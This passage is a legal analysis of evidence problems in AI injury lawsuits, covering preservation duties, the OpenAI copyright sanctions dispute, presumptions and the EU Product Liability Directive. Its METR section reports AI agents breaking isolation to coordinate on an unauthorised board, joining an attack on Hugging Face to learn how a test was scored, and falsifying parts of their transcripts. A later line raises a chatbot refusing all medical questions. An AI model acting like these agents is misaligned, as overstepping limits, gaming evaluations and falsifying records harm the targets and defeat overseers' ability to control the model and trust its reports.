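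A standalone chatbot falls under these rules only once the Commission has designated it. Approved researchers must study risks to society as a whole and be independent of commercial interests, so a plaintiff's expert couldn't use the scheme to prepare a lawsuit. The expert could still cite whatever the researchers published. Officials who obtain a company's secrets under either law must keep them confidential, and an injured person has no general right to see the officials' files.

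### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

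The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so METR could study why they took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, despite recognising that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. People who sue over a chatbot's answer rarely have such a record. Chains of thought are useful evidence of why a model acted, though they don't always reflect what determined its behaviour.

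OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that its data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim because, by the rule of three, even if METR had traced every message, agents missing from its data could have written up to 3% of the messages.

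METR had to accept several other things on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. OpenAI had replaced the affected system on July 6, which by its account erased the earlier messages. It also attested that no critical step was missing from the ten days before the replacement, but METR saw only one transcript from that period. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR couldn't query that model or rerun the tasks with different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

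The transcripts were also open to doubt because the agents could falsify them. METR estimates that they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. It found no large-scale tampering but couldn't rule it out. Toyota's engine computer could fail to record a fault, but it couldn't deliberately fake a record.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. It made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably. METR checked what it could by hand. If one of the investigators testified as an expert, OpenAI's lawyers could raise these problems, much as lawyers have in other cases where experts used AI.

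The report's chronology may be its most useful part for someone suing OpenAI for negligence. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations, and dealt with a weakness that had given agents administrator access to an internal system. On July 7 it approved restarting the experiments, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. The chronology supports California's allegation that OpenAI missed warning signs, but it also shows that the company had tried to fix the problem. METR got much of it from OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to invent facts that hurt it.

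### Independence when the developer sets the terms

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly. A plaintiff would need answers about the safeguards to prove breach and about the damage to prove damages.

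OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. California's figure of more than 80 incidents is directly relevant to that question, and the state got it using legal powers that METR doesn't have.

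OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred. In return, METR could describe the terms of the engagement and state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted, which is an assurance that readers of an ordinary company report don't get.

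METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its need for future invitations probably threatens its independence more than the credits do. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from bringing in investigators affected its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI. The narrow scope is a bigger problem, because even an honest investigator can't report on matters it has agreed not to examine.

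METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results, according to The Decoder. As long as this is voluntary, each company can decide which incidents to show the researchers. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency, has more power because it chooses its own questions and can issue subpoenas. But Congress bars anyone from using the board's accident reports in a suit for damages, so a similar agency for AI might learn far more than METR did and still not directly help injured people in court.

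### Using the findings in a private lawsuit

Official reports are hearsay, but Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception in civil cases for factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a suit over the crash of a Navy training plane, the Supreme Court held that the exception can cover an investigator's conclusions as well as facts. The other side can still have a report excluded by showing that it is untrustworthy, for example because the investigators lacked skill or had a motive to reach a certain result. California's exception is narrower and covers official records of an act, condition or event made at or near the time, so an investigator's later conclusions are harder to use in the San Francisco cases over ChatGPT.

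An attorney general's complaint doesn't qualify under either rule, because it contains allegations, not findings. A plaintiff who wants to use OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents needs the document in which OpenAI made it. OpenAI couldn't then exclude the admission as hearsay, because a party can't use the hearsay rule to exclude its own statements. Freedom-of-information requests seldom work, because the law usually exempts investigators' files. The plaintiff can instead ask OpenAI in discovery for copies of what it gave the state. Some judges allow this readily, while others want to know why each category of documents is relevant to the private claim. The patients suing UnitedHealth got an order for records of government investigations into its use of AI on claims like theirs.

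METR is a private organisation, so the exception for official findings doesn't cover its report. A plaintiff could call one of the investigators to testify or have another expert rely on the report. She could also subpoena the fuller private version, though OpenAI would object that it contains trade secrets. If plaintiffs did this often, companies would have another reason not to invite auditors.

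A court judgment for the state would help later plaintiffs more than any report. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let private shareholders rely on an earlier ruling, won by federal regulators, that a company's statement to shareholders was misleading. The company could not dispute the point again. If California proved in court that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety testing, later plaintiffs might be able to rely on that ruling too. They would still have to prove that the deception, or the danger it hid, had injured them.

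States often settle before any judgment, as many did with Meta in August 2026. A settlement isn't proof of wrongdoing, and plaintiffs generally can't use one as evidence of liability. But a state can require the company to disclose documents as part of the settlement. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies opened millions of pages of their internal documents to the public, and smokers' lawyers used such documents for years afterwards. If a state secured the same terms from an AI company, the woman in the ibuprofen case could read the company's test results and user complaints about drug interactions before she filed her suit.

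## Deleted or withheld evidence and legal presumptions

A subpoena or court order can't recover a record that no longer exists. Suppose the woman in the ibuprofen case wins access to the chatbot's hidden instructions for the day she asked her question, but the company says it overwrote them months ago. If it had a duty to keep them, the judge may be able to penalise it for spoliation. Otherwise she has to rely on rules that let a court infer a defect, or its effects, without direct proof.

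### When the duty to preserve begins

In US federal court, a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. The duty can begin before anyone sues. The party must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records, a step called a litigation hold. California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT injury suits are pending, have a similar rule. An appeals court there held in 2023 that the duty begins when a lawsuit is probable, not just possible.

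A chatbot company has no particular reason to expect a suit from one user among millions, so the woman's lawyer should write to it at once with her account name, the date of the conversation and a list of the records she needs. After that, the company can't easily claim it didn't know the records mattered.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss hurt the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as barring that party from using what remains of a damaged dataset. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. In *Hoffer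 v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York held that a preponderance of the evidence is enough to prove that intent.

Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a party had lost evidence through negligence. The committee that changed the rule reasoned that people who destroy a record on purpose probably expect it to hurt them, whereas a record lost through carelessness could have helped either side. The reasoning is sound, but it favours companies that delete data automatically. Nobody at such a company has to decide to destroy a particular conversation, and any evidence of a bad motive is in the company's own files.

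The rule also doesn't require a company to create records. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), some business customers have agreements under which the company never logs their prompts or the model's replies. If the woman had asked her question through the app of a pharmacy that had such an agreement, OpenAI would never have had a log of it.

### The OpenAI dispute up to the preservation order

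The longest dispute so far over lost AI evidence is in the news publishers' copyright suit against OpenAI. It began in November 2024, when the publishers lost programs and search results from one of OpenAI's inspection machines. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the newspaper was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI also says that no underlying data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches. If so, Rule 37(e) offers the publishers little help, because they could replace what they had lost, though at considerable expense. The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

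In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve its output logs, which contained users' conversations. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. She wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not."

Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on May 13, directed OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws required it. She noted that OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would do so voluntarily, and that the number of deleted conversations appeared to be significant. Three days later she declined to reconsider. She thought it too early to decide whether the order was proportionate or whether deletions would bias a sample, according to Maatman, Donoho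 and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

OpenAI objected that it had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order covered its free and paid consumer accounts and most use of its developer interface, but not its Enterprise or education products. OpenAI said it kept the data in a separate secure system that only a small legal and security team could access.

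Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is reasonable but weak, since people also delete chats about their health, jobs and marriages. Still, deletions can bias a sample without anyone intending it. If 2 in a million chats reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others, the surviving logs would show a rate of about 1.1 in a million.

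The continuing duty ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data for certain accounts listed by domain. The order therefore protected the publishers' evidence for less than five months, and it required OpenAI to keep private conversations that users had tried to delete.

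### The July 2026 sanctions motion

In January 2026, the parties were already disputing whether OpenAI had preserved its logs properly (Lidgett, 2026, *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*). In March, Wang postponed ruling on a request for sanctions, Bloomberg Law reports. The publishers filed a much broader motion on July 9.

The New York Times and the other publishers make two main accusations, the first of which is that OpenAI destroyed evidence. They say that after the newspaper sued in December 2023, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and virtually all its logs from the developer interface, and compressed tens of billions of other chats, on at least 24 occasions, so that nobody could search them. They also say that deletions continued after Wang's order, and that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations selected for the sample of 20 million as a result.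 It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

The second accusation is that OpenAI hid its ability to search. In September 2024 it told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. In May 2025 its employee Vincent Monaco declared that it also had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content. Wang later ordered Monaco to be deposed again because he had been poorly prepared the first time. The publishers say he admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search its logs. They also say that soon after the suit began, OpenAI had searched logs from its developer interface for the newspaper's own test prompts.

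Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, said that OpenAI "lied to the Times," the other plaintiffs, the public and the court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence."

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample but let them use it to show how the products work. They also want a finding that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, a jury instruction to that effect, and their costs.

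OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. OpenAI has also accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how its staff used OpenAI's models.

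No ruling on the July motion appears to be public. In October, OpenAI relied on the disputed sample to oppose the publishers' request for summary judgment (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Stein was still preparing to rule on fair use in November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

Some of the accusations are stronger than others. Compressing a file doesn't destroy it, and OpenAI decompressed old conversations to build the sample, so Rule 37(e) may not cover the compressed logs. OpenAI can argue that it had an innocent motive for deleting chats, which was to keep its privacy promises. The publishers answer that if a company falsely denies it can search its logs and continues to delete them, it must intend to keep them from its opponent. This would be a good argument if they prove that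 OpenAI knew its denials were false. But the public version of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's testimony, including his account of what OpenAI did to comply with the May order.

That order may give the publishers their best chance of a penalty, because a separate part of Rule 37 lets a judge penalise disobedience without finding that the party meant to deprive anyone of evidence. The publishers say OpenAI took no steps to comply, but OpenAI said publicly that it was storing the data under a legal hold. A deletion after September 26, 2025 may have broken the general duty to preserve evidence, but it would not have broken the order's continuing duty.

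Barring OpenAI from using the sample seems a more fitting penalty than a finding of systematic copying. Both sides' experts found only about one verbatim reproduction per million conversations, so the court would have to assume that the missing chats were very different from the rest to conclude that copying was systematic.

### What preserving a model would require

A chat log shows what the model wrote, but an expert who wants to find out how often it would have written the same thing needs a working copy of the whole system. The woman's letter should therefore ask the company to keep several things:

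| Item | Why her expert needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the exact version | A later version may answer differently |
| System prompt on that date | A line asking for short answers could remove a warning |
| Filters and routing rules | These determine which model answered and whether a safeguard ran |
| Settings, including temperature | These affect how much the answers vary |
| Saved memory and any search results | The model may have relied on text that the transcript doesn't show |

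Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is more expensive because it needs specialised servers and software that the company may have replaced. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise makes it harder for a competitor to call preservation impractical, though it doesn't cover filters or the settings used on a given day.

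A perfect copy of the model may not repeat the original answer, because small differences in how a server groups requests can change a reply even at temperature zero. If the dangerous answer never appeared in 1,000 runs, the company could suggest that the woman had altered her transcript, so she also needs the original log.

### Res ipsa loquitur

Courts have long allowed some plaintiffs to prove negligence without showing what the defendant did wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in a Liverpool street. He couldn't say what had happened inside, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself."

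Res ipsa loquitur traditionally requires that the accident be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that the plaintiff didn't contribute to it. California applied the doctrine generously in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. The court required all of them to explain what they had done.

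Like Ybarra, the woman in the ibuprofen case can't know what happened on the defendant's side. The company knows, and it also controls the model. But even careful developers produce chatbots that make mistakes, so a false answer isn't good evidence of negligence by itself. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* rejected an argument for negligence similar to hers. The company would also argue that she contributed to the injury by taking the pills without asking a pharmacist.

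The doctrine would fit better if the chatbot had shown her another patient's list of medicines and she had followed it. A jury could then reasonably infer that someone had failed to keep the accounts separate.

### The malfunction doctrine

Product liability has a similar rule that doesn't require negligence. A court can infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and if other causes weren't solely responsible. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family blamed on a refrigerator's wiring. The family couldn't identify the specific fault, but their experts gave evidence against the rival explanation, a grease fire on the stove, so New York's highest court let the case go to a jury.

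To use this doctrine, a plaintiff must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, then show that its answer was a malfunction. A malfunction is easiest to show when the product fails to do something it was plainly built to do. If the company advertised a filter that adds warnings about drug interactions, and the woman received no warning, she could compare the filter to a brake that didn't work. Without such a promise, the company can say that language models normally give occasional wrong answers.

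Outside tests can help a plaintiff, but a high failure rate may push her from a malfunction claim towards a design claim, even though it is stronger evidence of danger. If the chatbot warns people in 999 runs out of 1,000, the answer she received without a warning looks like a malfunction. If it omits the warning in 400 runs, the problem is probably in the design, and many states would require her to show that a safer alternative existed.

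Neither doctrine proves that she would have left the pills alone if the chatbot had warned her, so she still needs separate evidence of that.

### Market-share liability

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and few of the daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken.

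In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a daughter sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of a $1 million loss. New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989) and didn't excuse a company even if it could prove it hadn't made a particular mother's pills. Courts have rarely extended the idea to other products.

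Market-share liability wouldn't help most people injured by a chatbot, because they know which one they used but can't find out why it failed. The nearest equivalent to the DES cases would be an app that sends questions to several developers' models and keeps no record of which one replied. But the models wouldn't be interchangeable. Suppose the app divides its questions equally between two models, and the first gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time and the second 9%. Dividing damages by market share would make each developer pay half, even though the second model produces 90% of the dangerous answers. A plaintiff whose expert measured those rates could meet the ordinary civil standard of proof against the second developer without any special doctrine.

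### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has eased the burden of proof in its general product liability law. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a European job applicant in Derek Mobley's position.

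Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would have saved the publishers suing OpenAI a lot of work. The defendant can request evidence from the claimant too.

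Article 10 leaves the burden of proving defect, damage and causation on the claimant but adds five presumptions:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage |
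| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. They help the person who can't see inside the system, while the UK presumption that computers work properly has the opposite effect.

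Suppose the woman in the ibuprofen case lives in an EU country that has put the directive into national law, and the company released its chatbot there in 2027. Her medical file proves the damage. Her transcript and an outside test showing that the chatbot often omits the kidney warning should make her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its tests on drug interactions and the chatbot's hidden instructions.

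If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. She doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deprive her of evidence, as she would to get an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). The court could also presume that the defect caused her kidney failure, because that is a typical harm from failing to warn people on certain blood-pressure drugs about ibuprofen. The company could rebut the presumption of causation by proving that an infection had injured her kidneys, or that she had taken the ibuprofen before she asked the chatbot.

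If the company deleted the test results before she complained, the outcome is less certain. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the company can say it no longer has any. She might then argue, under the last presumption, that nobody can explain the model's answer without those records. She would still have to show that a defect was likely. The directive doesn't define "likely", which probably helps claimants most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact.

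The other two presumptions look less useful to her. The EU's detailed rules for high-risk AI probably don't apply to a general chatbot, so she may struggle to identify a mandatory safety rule that it broke. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, whereas a fluent, confident and false answer is dangerous because the malfunction isn't obvious.

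Her biggest legal problem may arise before any of this, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old law, a reader suffered a toxic reaction after an Austrian newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the false advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The woman would reply that she is suing over software that composes an answer for each user, not over a fixed text. That seems the better reading of a law written to cover AI, but the court hasn't ruled on it.

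Models released earlier remain under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the woman normally couldn't enforce the directive against a private company there. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

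The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped victims of discrimination, whom the product directive does not cover. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

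### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

American lawmakers have done less about evidence. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, and the law gives the woman no new records or presumptions.

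The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Plaintiffs now have to argue in each state that an AI system is a product before they can use the malfunction doctrine, and the Act would settle that question. They would still have to prove that a defect caused their injury.

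### The case against easing the burden

Presumptions can make companies pay for injuries they didn't cause. Suppose 1,000 people suffer kidney failure after a chatbot tells them that ibuprofen is safe, and the answer caused 300 of the cases. If nobody can tell which 300, each person's claim is only 30% likely to be right, so all 1,000 lose under the ordinary civil standard. If the court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it, all 1,000 win, including 700 whom the chatbot didn't injure. The ordinary rule produces fewer mistakes here, but they all deny compensation to people the chatbot did injure.

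Weak claims can also force large settlements. A company with a 10% chance of losing $500 million has an expected loss of $50 million. If a trial would cost it another $20 million, it would save money on average by paying anything up to $70 million to settle a case it would probably win. In 1995 a federal appeals court refused to let haemophiliacs infected with HIV sue drug companies as a class, partly for this reason. The companies had won 12 of the first 13 trials, but a single class trial might have bankrupted them.

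Such pressure can deprive the public of useful products. After Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin while being sued over it, American women had no approved drug for morning sickness for 30 years. A chatbot company might respond by having its chatbot refuse all medical questions, including those where a correct answer would have sent someone to hospital in time. Strict penalties for lost logs would also encourage companies to keep everyone's conversations for years.

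Supporters of presumptions can reply that the company often has the evidence that would separate the 300 from the 700. Its logs may show who had already taken the pills, who mentioned an infection and who received a warning later in the conversation. Under the ordinary rule, the company does better by not producing those records. A rebuttable presumption gives it a reason to produce them, which could reduce mistaken rulings for either side. Plaintiffs also face pressure to settle, since someone facing $300,000 in expert fees may accept very little or never sue.

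This reply works best for the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose, because an honest company can avoid it by obeying the disclosure order. It works less well for the presumption based on excessive difficulty, which can apply even after a company has handed over everything it has. That presumption has to be justified by arguing that the developer chose to sell a system whose answers nobody can fully explain, and should bear more of the resulting risk than the person who trusted it. This is a defensible way to decide who should pay, but it doesn't help the court determine what caused the injury.
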